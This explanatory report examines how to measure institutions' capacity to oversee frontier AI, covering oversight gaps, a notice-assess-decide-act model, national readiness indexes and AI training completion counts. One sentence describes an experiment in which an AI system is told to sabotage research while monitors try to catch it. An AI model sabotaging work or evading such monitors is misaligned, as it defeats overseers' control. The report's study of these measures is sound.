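# Measuring whether institutions have real capacity to oversee advanced AI

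## What does it mean for an institution to be able to oversee advanced AI?

Oversight capacity is the ability to understand what an AI developer or AI system is doing and exercise informed control over it. The overseeing institution may be a government regulator, a public testing laboratory or a safety team inside the company that builds the system. Most attention goes to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because their abilities have grown faster than the evidence about their risks.

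Governments and companies often cite the number of laws passed, specialists hired, courses completed or models tested as a sign that they have the capacity to oversee AI. Each number is a proxy, which is easy to collect and stands in for something harder to observe. Judging a proxy requires a fairly exact idea of what it stands for, and "capacity to oversee AI" has several parts that are easy to confuse.

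On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always retain control over AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) urges all nations to rally behind this principle. Burnham read out part of a letter he had just received from Britain's AI Security Institute, which said that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, that there is evidence this speeds up development, and that how far it will go is highly uncertain (Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute also said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable proof exists that they will work for more powerful systems. Burnham's principle is an aim,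 and whether any institution could hold a developer to it is a question of fact.

### The main public institutions

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) exists to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and it develops and tests ways to reduce them. It has been part of the Cabinet Office, at the centre of British government, since the reorganisation set out in *Machinery of Government changes* (Cabinet Office, 2026).

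Its American counterpart is CAISSI, part of NIST, the US Commerce Department's standards agency. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it is the industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial AI systems, above all for national-security risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. Older documents use its previous names, the AI Safety Institute (until 2025) and CAISI (until 2026). The newest name follows the federal government's switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence", a term that some experts find more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*).

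The EU AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. To do so, it can evaluate models, request information from developers and apply sanctions, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*.

California's Office of Emergency Services collects reports of critical safety incidents from frontier developers so that the state can track severe events and address them promptly, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The office also receives large developers' assessments of the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

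### Oversight, capacity and the gap between need and practice

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful definitions, though its subject is narrower: the use of AI to do AI research. It defines an actor as having oversight of the research process to the extent that the actor understands the process and exercises informed control over it to get the outputs it wants, for instance by reviewing AI-written work for errors. Oversight in this sense requires both understanding and control. An inspector who can read every log of a training run but cannot stop it lacks control, while a minister who can stop the run but cannot tell a dangerous run from a routine one lacks the understanding that would make that control informed.

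Chan and colleagues then separate three quantities:

- Oversight demand is how much oversight the situation needs.
- Oversight achieved is how much actually takes place.
- Oversight capacity is the ability to achieve it, which includes expertise as well as resources such as staff time and monitoring tools.

The oversight gap is the demand for oversight minus the oversight achieved. Capacity is not part of this calculation, though it can increase the oversight achieved. Chan and colleagues stress that capacity "does not directly translate" into oversight, since an organisation may forgo oversight because of its cost or through negligence. For example, a company may have twenty qualified reviewers, but if its managers skip the review to meet a launch date, no oversight takes place.

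An institution can improve every year and still fall further behind. Suppose a laboratory's work calls for 100 careful reviews a month and the overseers complete 50. Two years later they complete 100, but the laboratory has automated much of its research and now needs 400, so the monthly shortfall has grown from 50 reviews to 300. The numbers are invented, but Chan and colleagues describe how such a gap could grow: automated researchers can produce more experiments, code and decisions per hour than people can, and faster progress may raise the stakes of each decision. Automation can also make oversight easier, because AI systems leave extensive logs and a company can monitor them continuously in a way that human staff would not accept.

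Nobody can state the gap as a single figure, because people disagree about how much money and research speed to give up for oversight, and so there is no agreed level of demand. Chan and colleagues therefore track changes in demand without setting its absolute level. Of the 14 metrics they propose, they mark three as informative about capacity, four about oversight achieved and six about demand. One capacity metric comes from an experiment in which a company instructs an AI system to sabotage research and counts how many attempts its monitors catch. This tests ability well, but Chan and colleagues point out that it does not quite measure the oversight achieved in daily work. A closer measure of the gap is the share of AI-generated code and analyses that turn out to have defects, sorted by how much review each piece received.

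For these definitions to apply to governments, "resources" must include access and authority. A company already has its own logs and can switch off its own machines, but a public institution has to obtain information before it can understand a system, and it needs legal power or the developer's consent before it can control one.

Many official definitions of capacity are much narrower. In the glossary for a survey on policy evaluation, the OECD (2023) defines capacities as an organisation's resources for evaluation "both in terms of people and of budget". This was a sensible choice for a survey comparing many countries. But if the same definition were applied to AI, a large, well-funded agency would count as having capacity even if no developer had ever given it access to a model.

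### Four steps to an intervention

An intervention is an act that changes what a developer or a system does, such as a required fix, a delayed release, a withdrawal or a halt. An institution must complete four steps before it can intervene. It might need to intervene, for example, if a new model's safeguards fail and the model gives usable help with attacks on computer networks.

- **Notice.** Someone at the institution learns that the safeguards fail.
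- **Assess.** Its specialists work out whether the failure is repeatable and how much harm it could do.
- **Decide.** An official with the authority to do so chooses a response.
- **Act.** The institution carries out the response and the developer changes something.

Other sources divide the process differently. *California SB 53* (2025), the law behind the state's incident reports, refers to government's ability to "monitor, assess, and respond". *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) argues that effective governance depends on the capacity to observe, interpret, influence and adapt, and that rules alone are not enough. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), Chinese authorities are extending the country's four-phase emergency system (prevent, warn, respond, recover) to AI. Those phases include the time before and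 after an emergency, whereas the four steps above all belong to a single response. The four steps also separate deciding from acting, which the California wording covers with the single word "respond", because an institution can reach the right decision and have no means of carrying it out.

An institution must succeed at every step, so its overall chance of success is the product of its chances at each one. Suppose it has a 0.9 chance of noticing a dangerous problem, 0.8 of assessing it correctly, 0.9 of deciding to intervene and 0.2 of making the intervention happen. Its overall chance is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.2, or about 13%. These figures and the variations on them below are invented.

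| Case | Notice | Assess | Decide | Act | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 13% |
| Perfect noticing | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 14% |
| Perfect noticing, assessing and deciding | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 20% |
| Better acting | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 39% |

An institution that looked excellent at noticing, assessing and deciding, but had only a 20% chance of acting, would still fail about seven times in eight. Perfect noticing would raise its success rate by one percentage point, while raising its chance of acting to 60% would triple that rate. The overall chance of success cannot exceed the chance at the weakest step, so even if this institution did the first three steps perfectly, it would succeed only 20% of the time.

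The multiplication assumes that each chance is conditional on success at the earlier steps. The 0.2 has to mean that the institution brings about a change in one out of five problems that it has noticed, assessed correctly and decided to act on. If 0.2 were instead the share of all dangerous problems that ended in an intervention, including those nobody noticed, it would already be the final answer, and multiplying would count the earlier failures twice.

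Even with the right kind of figures, the calculation is only a rough estimate. The extra problems that a better detector picks up may be fainter and harder to assess than the obvious ones, in which case perfect detection would yield less than the 14% in the table. The calculation also ignores false alarms. An institution that blocked every release would catch all the real problems, but it would also block many releases that had no problem. Some problems also recur, which gives the institution more than one chance to catch them. Three independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would succeed at least once about a third of the time. But the attempts are hardly independent if the obstacle is a missing legal power, because the institution will still lack that power next month.

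Deciding may be harder than the 0.9 suggests. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, discusses what the International AI Safety Report calls the "evidence dilemma", in which officials who act early may lock in a badly aimed measure, but waiting for better evidence may leave people exposed to harm. Xavier proposes setting triggers in advance, so that stricter controls or a suspension follow automatically if a certain capability or pattern of incidents appears. Officials can then make the hard decision at a calmer time. Xavier did not test the proposal, and it still depends on someone noticing that the condition has been met and someone having the means to enforce the suspension.

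### Inputs, activities, outputs and outcomes

People who evaluate public programmes sort their measures into four kinds. Much of the vocabulary comes from foreign aid, but the OECD (2024) notes in its evaluation glossary that the concepts are now widely used elsewhere, including in domestic policy.

Input indicators record what an institution has. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, reported in mid-2026 that it had £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, figures that anyone can look up and compare. Activity indicators record what an institution does, such as the number of pre-deployment evaluations it runs (tests of a model's dangerous abilities or safeguards before release). Output indicators record what it produces, such as published assessments. NIST's list of these includes CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Outcome indicators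 record what changes as a result, such as a developer repairing a safeguard before release because government testers broke it.

Under the OECD's working definitions from 2000, an agency is efficient if it turns inputs into outputs economically, and effective if its outputs lead to the outcomes it wants. A testing institute could be efficient, publishing many rigorous assessments per pound, and still have no effect on any developer. GLM-5.2 shows how this might happen. Z.ai released the model with open weights, so anyone can download the numbers that make it work. An assessment can warn users about the model, but it cannot recall copies they have already downloaded.

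Outcomes are the measure most people care about and the hardest to establish. If a developer repairs a safeguard after a government test, the test may have prompted the repair, or the developer's own staff may have found the fault the same week. Inputs don't raise this doubt about causes, and budget figures are available every year whether or not anything went wrong, which helps explain why official accounts lean on inputs. But staff and money for testing go mainly into noticing and assessing problems. In the invented example above, making both steps perfect would raise the chance of a successful intervention from 13% to 18%.

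### Does the number measure the right thing, and does it predict anything?

Oversight capacity cannot be observed directly. Psychologists have long had the same problem with personality, so they ask whether a test has construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper on AI benchmarks, explains this as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is intended to measure. Construct validity depends partly on content validity, which is whether the tasks cover all the important aspects of the phenomenon. A measure of oversight capacity that covered testing skill but not access to models would lack content validity, however accurately it measured the skill.

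*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) shows how assessing a policy can be confused with assessing an institution. Assessors score its "Institutional Capacity" criterion by reading a country's policy. The country scores badly if the policy names no oversight body, and well if it specifies dedicated funding and requires technical, legal and ethical expertise. This is a reasonable way to grade a policy, which is the framework's purpose. It has a serious flaw as a measure of an institution, because a country could score well on the day the law passed, before anyone had hired any engineers. Xavier makes the general point that indicators are necessary but should not be taken as a complete picture of how well governance works.

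Predictive validity, a separate property, is the extent to which a score forecasts later performance. In the standard example, an employer compares applicants' scores on a hiring test with their supervisors' later ratings. The equivalent for oversight would be to score a number of institutions and later see which of them intervened effectively when a dangerous problem arose.

A measure can accurately describe an institution's ability to oversee AI without predicting whether it will intervene, or predict intervention without describing ability. Budget is a poor description of ability, yet it might predict interventions quite well if governments that spend heavily on an agency also tend to back it in disputes. A realistic exercise could measure an agency's ability very accurately but predict little, because ministers overrule the agency whenever a real case comes up. Checking which of these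 holds requires a record of real problems, and an institution that has never faced a serious one has no failures or successes to examine.

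## What do national AI readiness scores measure?

Serious tests of a government's ability to oversee AI are rare, so comparisons between countries rest mostly on the public record of laws, strategies, agencies and budgets. Several organisations turn that record into national scores. *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* (Puerta Pereira, 2025) described nine such indexes, and more have appeared since. "Readiness" can mean readiness to use AI, build an AI industry, protect people's rights or deal with dangerous models, and a country may be well ahead on one and far behind on another.

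### The World Internet Conference assessment

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, contains the assessment most closely related to the oversight of frontier models. The conference is best known for its summit in Wuzhen, China. China's premier, Li Qiang, addressed the opening of this year's summit, according to Xinhua's *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit opens with shared vision* (2026).

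Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, Qiao Qian of Renmin University of China, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the programme behind the report. The writing group came from Chinese research institutions and the conference. The longer list of contributors includes staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax, which develop AI models and are companies that a government would have to oversee. It also includes European organisations such as SaferAI and the British Standards Institution. The report presents its conclusions as the writing group's own, not those of any institution or country.

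The assessment covers 24 countries, of which 13 are high-income, eight upper-middle-income and three lower-middle- or low-income. It has six dimensions:

- laws, official bodies and standards
- safety research, model testing and control over deployment
- disclosure, incident reporting and independent checks
- monitoring of risks and response to incidents
- the division of responsibility, including for data and supply chains
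- international cooperation, training and public participation

These contain 22 secondary indicators, which contain 130 tertiary indicators. Each tertiary indicator is a yes-or-no question that researchers answer, such as whether the country has a current national AI strategy. For each one, they record the document, its date and the evidence for their judgment.

The researchers then place the country in one of five tiers on each secondary indicator, from S (highest) through A, B and C to D. Each tier has its own list of required facts. The researchers start at S and work down until they reach a tier whose conditions the country meets, without adding up points or applying weights. The World Internet Conference describes countries in Tier S or A as having "relatively stable arrangements".

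Laws, institutions and standards count if they existed on 31 August 2026. Actions such as enforcement, incident response and exercises count if they took place between 1 January 2024 and that date. Unlike many indexes, the method does not count adopting a rule as implementing it. For indicators that concern implementation, the country needs a record of action.

### From Tier D to Tier S

Indicator 1.1 covers laws, policies and ethical rules. A country with none of these starts in Tier D. If its government publishes a national AI strategy and a set of ethical principles, it moves up to Tier C. If a minister then submits an AI bill to parliament, the country moves up to Tier B, because a pending bill meets the condition for "dedicated legislation or rules" even though it does not yet bind anyone.

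Next, the data-protection authority calls in a chatbot company to discuss its product. This moves the country into Tier A, the tier for "relatively stable arrangements", even though it has no AI law in force. Tier A requires one item from the list of laws and bills, plus one investigation, regulatory meeting or decision about a specific AI product.

Tier S is much harder to reach. The country needs an AI law in force across all sectors, binding duties for general-purpose or generative models, and legal provisions on AI-generated content. It must keep its strategy and ethical principles, and an authority must have issued a penalty, ban or other decision on a specific product. Tier A therefore covers a very wide range, from the country with a pending bill and one meeting to a country that satisfies every Tier S condition except the provisions on AI-generated content.

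The title of Indicator 1.3 includes "willingness to govern, and implementation capacity", but a country can reach Tier A with documents alone. Tier A requires a permanent body or a dedicated post for AI governance, and mandatory rules for the government's own use of AI. It also requires either a budget, a public register of government AI systems, an audit report or a training programme for civil servants. An appointment notice, a rulebook and a course announcement would be enough, whatever the size of the body or the quality of the course. The rules govern how officials use AI, so they give the state no power over a developer. Only Tier S requires both an audit and public evidence that the government acted on the audit's recommendations.

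The same approach earns a country at most Tier B on indicator 4.3, which covers emergency response. An emergency plan that mentions AI and a written agreement between agencies are enough for that tier. For Tier A, the country must also have run an exercise with an AI scenario or handled a real AI incident since 2024. For Tier S, it must have handled a real incident and have a review or improvement measures that resulted from it. These demands are sensible, but they mean that Tier A is evidence of practice on indicator 4.3 and may be evidence only of paperwork on indicator 1.3.

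### Results for the 24 countries

The table below covers half of the 22 indicators and gives the share of countries that the World Internet Conference placed in Tier S or A on each. The last column shows the minimum a country needs for Tier A in addition to laws, plans and official bodies.

| Indicator | Share in Tier S or A | Also needed for Tier A |
|---|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | about two-thirds | membership of the international AI standards committee |
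| Monitoring risk signals | about two-thirds | a published risk report, plus regular reports or a warning |
| Laws, policies and ethical rules | more than half | one investigation, meeting or decision |
| Coordination and dedicated regulators | more than half | published guidance or a record of a meeting |
| Taking part in international mechanisms | more than half | participation and memberships |
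| Independent verification | more than 40% | nothing further |
| Incident response and recovery | about 40% | one exercise or one real incident |
| Red teaming and system-level tests | under 40% | published test results |
| Cross-border notification and joint exercises | under 30% | one multinational exercise |
| Incident reporting and near misses | about a quarter | an official record of a specific incident |
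| Risk mitigation and deployment control | about a fifth | one actual suspension, withdrawal or restriction |

Red teaming means trying to break a system's safeguards. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not.

The World Internet Conference concludes that institutions are the most developed part of governance, while technical evaluation, verification and accountability lag behind. The shares support this, but the last column suggests that the method accounts for some of the gap. Countries do best where publications and memberships are enough for Tier A, and worst where Tier A requires a record of action.

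One explanation is that governments don't act on everything they put in writing. But a country may also have no record of action because it has had no need to act. A country with a good reporting channel and a law that obliges companies to report AI incidents stays in Tier B on incident reporting if no company has yet had an incident to report. A government that could suspend a dangerous system but has never needed to cannot reach Tier A on deployment control. The figure of about a fifth is therefore the share of countries that have both the arrangements and a record of using them, and the share that could stop a deployment may be larger.

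Fewer than 30% of the countries have taken part in a multinational exercise with an AI scenario and also have a sharing agreement or joint warnings. Governments can hold exercises without waiting for an emergency, so this result is probably the clearest sign in the assessment of a real gap in practice.

The results also bear on the four steps to an intervention: notice, assess, decide and act. Monitoring belongs to noticing, red teaming to assessing, and deployment control mainly to acting. At most about five of the 24 countries can be in Tier S or A on all three, because only about five reach those tiers on deployment control. The number may be lower, since those five may not all do well on the other two. Multiplying the three shares would be wrong, because they are proportions of countries, and countries that are strong in one area may well be strong in another.

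A country can also earn credit for work its government did not do, because the assessment covers companies and research institutions as well as the state. For red teaming, researchers accept results from any domestic institution, and their sources include the model cards and system cards in which companies describe their own tests. A country with a large AI developer could therefore score well because the developer tests its own models and publishes the results. Those results are useful information about the country, but poor evidence that anyone outside the company could check the tests.

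High-income countries have higher readiness overall. The upper-middle-income and lowest-income groups have similar levels, but the lowest-income group contains only Egypt, Ethiopia and India, which is too few to support a general claim about poorer countries. The World Internet Conference says its findings should not be extended to countries outside the sample.

### Which indexes concern oversight?

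Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) compiled the Government AI Readiness Index 2025 for the consultancy Oxford Insights. The index uses 69 indicators, grouped into six pillars, to assess how far governments in 195 countries can "harness AI to benefit the public". Three of the pillars cover AI infrastructure, adoption in the public sector, and the development and spread of AI through the economy. The Governance and Resilience pillars are closer to oversight, and Resilience includes monitoring and preparing for new risks to national security. Overall, though, the index mainly concerns the use of AI, so a country with fast computers, widely used government chatbots and a growing AI industry will score well.

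The second edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI compares 135 countries from a human rights standpoint. According to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, one local expert in each country gathered the evidence, which covers November 2023 to September 2025. The index combines AI policy, civil society engagement and "enabling conditions". Much of it concerns a broader kind of oversight than the control of frontier models, with topics that include workers' rights, gender equality and the disclosure of algorithms in public services.

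This index records whether a policy has been implemented and whether it is legally binding, as well as whether it exists. The Global Center on AI Governance found evidence of implementation in only 55% of the cases where a country had an active framework on a topic, and in 45% of cases in the Global South. In Global South countries, 78% of the frameworks were non-binding, compared with 42% in the Global North.

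*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* reports that the AGILE Index covers 40 countries with four pillars, 17 dimensions and 43 indicators. The index assesses AI governance in general, using evidence that includes policy documents and information about the conditions in which a country governs AI. It is therefore broader than a test of whether a government could control a particular developer.

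*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* has the narrowest unit of the five. Its evaluators collect a country's official laws, strategies, guidance and budgets as they stood on a chosen date, and score them together from 1 to 5 on many detailed points. They score what the policies provide "on paper" and do not estimate enforcement or results. They also score a rule's legal force separately from its detail, so the EU's AI Act would get a 5 for legal force and Singapore's detailed but voluntary framework a 2. When the framework was published in August 2026, it had not yet been applied to any country's full collection of policies.

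| Index | What it measures | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| World Internet Conference | publicly documented arrangements and actions in a country, including those of companies | oversight of frontier AI |
| Government AI Readiness Index (Iida and colleagues) | a government's ability to obtain public benefit from AI | mostly adoption |
| Global Index on Responsible AI (Global Center on AI Governance) | policies, their implementation, civil society and enabling conditions | protection of rights, including oversight |
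| AGILE Index | a country's AI governance and its setting | governance in general |
| *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* | the text of a dated set of national policies | oversight and innovation, on paper |

Other indexes measure things less related to oversight. The Global AI Index from the industry alliance WITSA (2026) measures how developed AI ecosystems are in 128 economies. The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* sorts countries into tiers by how well their AI policies and practices fit democratic values.

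China's rank depends heavily on the index used. It comes eighth in the world in the index by Iida and colleagues, and fifth in Asia on the Global Index on Responsible AI, with 43.58 points out of 100. A Chinese governance index ranks it second in the world, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026). These rankings do not contradict one another, because each index measures something different, but an official could cite one to show that China is ahead or another to show that it is behind.

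### Missing evidence and borrowed laws

All of these indexes depend heavily on what researchers can find. When researchers for the World Internet Conference find no evidence of an arrangement in the listed sources, they mark it "no". The report warns that the arrangement may still exist, and that countries differ in how much they disclose. But the "no" still counts toward the country's tier, and readers of the charts cannot tell a country that lacks an emergency plan from one that keeps its plan secret. This matters especially for frontier AI, because governments may have good reasons not to publish security test results or incident details.

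Iida and colleagues face the same difficulty with China. They think China's rank probably understates its abilities, because outsiders have limited information about government projects and where it has deployed AI.

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* has evaluators mark an item "not scorable" if a search cannot establish whether the provision exists, leave it out of the average and report how much of the scheme they scored. Suppose researchers confirm that 12 of 20 arrangements exist and three do not, but cannot determine whether the other five exist. Counting those five as absent gives 12 out of 20, or 60%, while leaving them out gives 12 out of 15, or 80%, with 75% of the items covered.

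Either figure can mislead on its own. The lower one penalises a country for secrecy or for publishing in a language the researchers read badly, while the higher one may reward a government that publishes its successes and hides its failures. Reporting both, along with the coverage, would at least show how much of the result depends on the missing evidence.

The World Internet Conference credits France, Germany and Italy with EU regulations that apply directly in member states. This is legally correct, since a developer in Paris must obey the AI Act. But the EU AI Office has the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, so a high tier for France does not show that French officials could act on their own. Crediting countries with EU law also means one regulation can change the answers for three of the 24 countries. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* avoids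 this by assessing the EU separately.

The World Internet Conference allows state and provincial laws to count toward a country's tier, with a note on where they apply. A rule in one American state can therefore help the United States reach a higher tier, even if the officials who enforce it have no authority in the other 49.

### What an average can hide

The World Internet Conference does not give countries total scores or ranks. This avoids a serious problem with averages, which let a strength in one area make up for a complete absence in another.

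*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* gives each of its five categories a default weight of 20%. Human oversight and intervention, which covers the authority and technical means to pause, restrict or retire a system, is one of five criteria in the safety category, so it makes up 4% of the total, the same as economic growth. A country with no provision for human intervention and full marks for everything else would score 4.84 out of 5 overall and 4.2 for safety. Only the score for the individual criterion would show that nobody had the power to stop a system.

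To guard against this danger, the framework recommends starting with the category and criterion results, testing other weights, and having evaluators score independently before they discuss their differences. It describes equal weighting as a transparent starting point. That is a fair defence, because equal weighting prevents evaluators from adjusting the weights after they see who benefits.

In the pillar scores that Iida and colleagues published, the United States comes first overall, with 91.77 for AI infrastructure and 88.16 for development and diffusion. Its Governance score is 82.50, lower than the 93.55 of Portugal, which comes 28th overall. If the ranking used only the average of Governance and Resilience, the two pillars nearest to oversight, Denmark would rise from 11th to first and the United States would fall to 14th. This shows how much a country's rank can depend on its computing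 power and industry. Neither pillar is specific to frontier models, so the new order would still be a loose guide to which countries could oversee one.

Small differences in rank also depend on the weights. The 2024 edition gave every indicator, dimension and pillar equal weight, according to UCLA's *Data Critique*. A simple average of the six pillars in the 2025 edition would put South Korea (80.5) just ahead of the Netherlands (79.9), but the published ranking has the Netherlands fourth and South Korea fifth. The newer edition must therefore combine the pillars in some other way.

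Ranks can also change when nothing has happened in the country. Oxford Insights first published the 2025 index in December with incorrect scores, and replaced it in January 2026. *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (Cruz, 2025) used the December figures, which put China sixth, South Korea eighth and the Philippines 49th. The corrected version puts China eighth, South Korea fifth and the Philippines 43rd. The 2025 edition also introduced a new central question and went from three pillars to six, so some of China's rise from 23rd to eighth may come from the redesign.

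The World Internet Conference leaves out national totals, but part of the problem remains because it pools the indicators within each dimension to compare dimensions and income groups. In the monitoring and response dimension, about two-thirds of countries do well on monitoring, but only about 40% do well on incident response. A single share for the dimension hides that difference.

### The case for national scores

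Despite these faults, the scores can be useful, especially for finding what is missing. If researchers have searched properly and found no duty to report incidents, that is worth knowing before an incident happens. The detailed results are most useful as a list of things to check, where a "no" is a reason to ask the government concerned.

Scoring countries also costs less than inspecting each country's agencies, and researchers can repeat the scoring. The World Internet Conference wants countries to use its results to set priorities for building capacity. The Global Center on AI Governance argues that its index helps civil society groups see what governments have promised and hold them to it. Neither use requires a precise ranking. Using a score to forecast how a country would perform in a crisis is much harder, and most of the evidence on whether composite scores can do this comes from fields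 with longer records than AI.

Governments pay attention to their rankings. Kazakhstan's AI ministry publicised a rise of 16 places to 60th in the Oxford Insights ranking, according to The Diplomatic Insight's *Kazakhstan Emerges as Central Asia's Leader in AI Readiness*. That December figure has been withdrawn, and the corrected rank is 58th. A government that wants to climb will look for the easiest way to meet the criteria, so the criteria can influence what it does. On the World Internet Conference's indicator 1.3, a country that already has a governance body and rules for its own use of AI can reach Tier A by announcing a training course. On indicator 4.3, by contrast, a country with an emergency plan and a coordination agreement has to hold an exercise, and its officials may learn from it that the plan does not work.

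## What does a count of completed training courses show?

Announcing a training course can be enough to raise a country's tier in a national assessment. Governments also publish how many people have finished such courses, and the totals can reach millions. A completion is an activity indicator because it shows only that someone finished a course. Whether that person can now help oversee an AI developer depends on what the course taught and how much of it they learned.

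### The figures and the courses behind them

India reports the largest numbers. In a national learning campaign from 2 to 10 April 2026, public employees completed more than 31.8 million courses in all subjects, according to News On AIR's *SĀDHANA Saptah 2026 recorded over 3.18 crore course completions* (2026). About 4.6 million people completed at least one course, an average of about seven each in nine days. About 3.66 million employees took at least one course related to AI.

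Under the *AI Daksh Program* (2026), employees who completed three AI courses during the campaign earned a badge. The courses are short. Three beginners' courses in the *Indicative List of AI courses* (2026) from the Tea Board, an Indian government body, take 3 hours and 45 minutes in total: one on generative AI, one on large language models (the technology behind chatbots) and one on AI in public services.

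The British total is harder to interpret. *AI Skills Boost* (2026), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), reports 1,001,147 completed AI courses between June 2025 and January 2026, under a programme that aims to train 10 million workers by 2030. Unlike the target, the total counts courses rather than people, so someone who completes three courses adds three to it. The total includes courses taken by customers and employees of 11 companies, among them Google and Barclays, and the courses range from basic AI literacy to machine learning engineering. It also includes civil servants' completions of the government's own course, but DSIT withholds the breakdown as commercially sensitive, so outsiders can't work out how many of the completions were by officials.

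The government's own course was part of an annual training drive for the whole civil service, whose 2025 theme was "AI for All", according to the UK Civil Service's *One Big Thing* (2025). *Part 1*, a page from the UK tax authority, HMRC, says the first part takes 15 minutes and explains what AI is, how government already uses it and why it matters to the employee's job. National Technology News' *HMRC puts over 25,000 staff through AI training* reports that only 13.2% of HMRC's staff had completed that part. It also reports that just over a third of staff had received AI training, but that figure counts the 25,549 people HMRC had trained to use Microsoft's Copilot assistant.

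Rwanda made one online course mandatory for its entire public service, and nearly 200,000 people have completed it, according to Apolitical (2026), the company that provides it. Apolitical's *How the UAE government made AI training mandatory* describes the course as covering the main benefits and risks of AI in the public sector and ways to use AI. This knowledge is useful in a clinic or a tax office, but judging a developer's safety tests requires far more expertise.

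The number of completions is a poor measure of the amount of training, as a much smaller British programme shows. The AI Accelerator trains government data scientists in machine learning for two days a week over 12 weeks, with a third of the time spent on hackathons and real projects, according to CDDO's *Celebrating AI Appreciation Day with AI Accelerator* (2025). It had 49 graduates in its first year, according to the UK government's *One year of the AI Accelerator* (2026). At 24 days each, they spent 1,176 working days in training. The roughly 9,500 HMRC employees who finished the 15-minute module spent about 320 working days on it in total. The Accelerator therefore provided nearly four times as much training with about one two-hundredth of the completions. However, it trains people to build AI systems, and a graduate would need further knowledge to inspect one built by a company.

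### The EU's duty to support AI literacy

EU law gives organisations that develop or use AI a duty concerning their staff's AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks. When Article 4 of the AI Act began to apply in February 2025, it required them to ensure "a sufficient level" of literacy, according to the European Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy*. Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms* reported that a November 2025 proposal would have replaced the requirement with encouragement.

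Legislators compromised. The European Parliament adopted the amending law on 16 June 2026 (*Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and it entered into force on 27 July (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*). Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", taking account of what their staff already know and where they will use the AI. They do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level of literacy.

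According to *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, an organisation can choose anything from self-study to a course in several stages, and it needs no outside certificate or AI officer. The regulator recommends recording the type, content and length of the training and who took part, because a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if harm results. It also recommends regular checks on whether the training met its objectives.

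Completion records are therefore better evidence of compliance than they used to be. Under the earlier wording, an organisation could have fallen short even if every employee had finished a course, because they might not have learned enough. Now the duty is mainly to make an effort, though an organisation that gave everyone the same generic course, whatever their job, might still fail to meet it. Article 4 covers people who operate or use AI on an organisation's behalf, so a regulator that uses AI has the same duty towards its own staff, but it does not have to train them to supervise developers under that article.

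### Kirkpatrick's four levels

In the late 1950s, the American management scholar Donald Kirkpatrick proposed a way of evaluating training that trainers still use. Its four levels are shown here with examples for a course on overseeing AI.

| Level | Question | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction | Did participants find the course useful? | a satisfaction survey |
| Learning | Do they know or can they do more than before? | a scored test before and after |
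| Behaviour | Do they work differently? | how often reviewers query gaps in a developer's safety report |
| Results | Does the institution achieve more? | faults that developers repair because of its reviews |

A completion falls below the first level, since someone can finish a course and think it was a waste of time.

Official evaluations often go a little further than counting completions. In the UK Civil Service's *OBT 2024 Evaluation*, which assessed the previous year's course on innovation, 88% of respondents said after the course that they understood how to apply the innovation process, up from 52% before it. This is encouraging, but it measures how well people think they understand the process. The second survey also got only 60,404 responses, against 151,869 for the first, and the people who got the least out of the course may have been the least likely to answer. The evaluators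 also collected 2,411 case studies of changes that teams had tried. These are some evidence of behaviour, but the teams chose what to submit and judged for themselves how easily others could copy it.

American evidence is limited in a similar way. The InnovateUS programme has trained 250,000 public servants, and its first report on them has encouraging findings about their confidence, according to Reboot Democracy's *From Curiosity to Capability*. It is not yet known whether the training affects their everyday work.

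A count of completed courses does not show whether the training raised workers' output. DSIT assumes that training could raise a worker's output by 1%. It multiplies that by average output of about £77,000 and by 10 million workers to get more than £7.5 billion a year, a figure it calls highly uncertain. An evaluation would need to measure the effect on output that DSIT assumes to be 1%.

Completion counts remain popular partly because software produces them by the next morning at almost no cost. Managers can also raise them on their own by making a course compulsory. In the United Arab Emirates, 50.5% of enrolled public servants had finished a mandatory AI course two months after its launch. Observing changed behaviour, by contrast, takes months and may show that the course did not work. Another reason is pressure from industry and regulators for compliance steps that someone can verify,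 according to *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025).

### Does completing a course change what people do?

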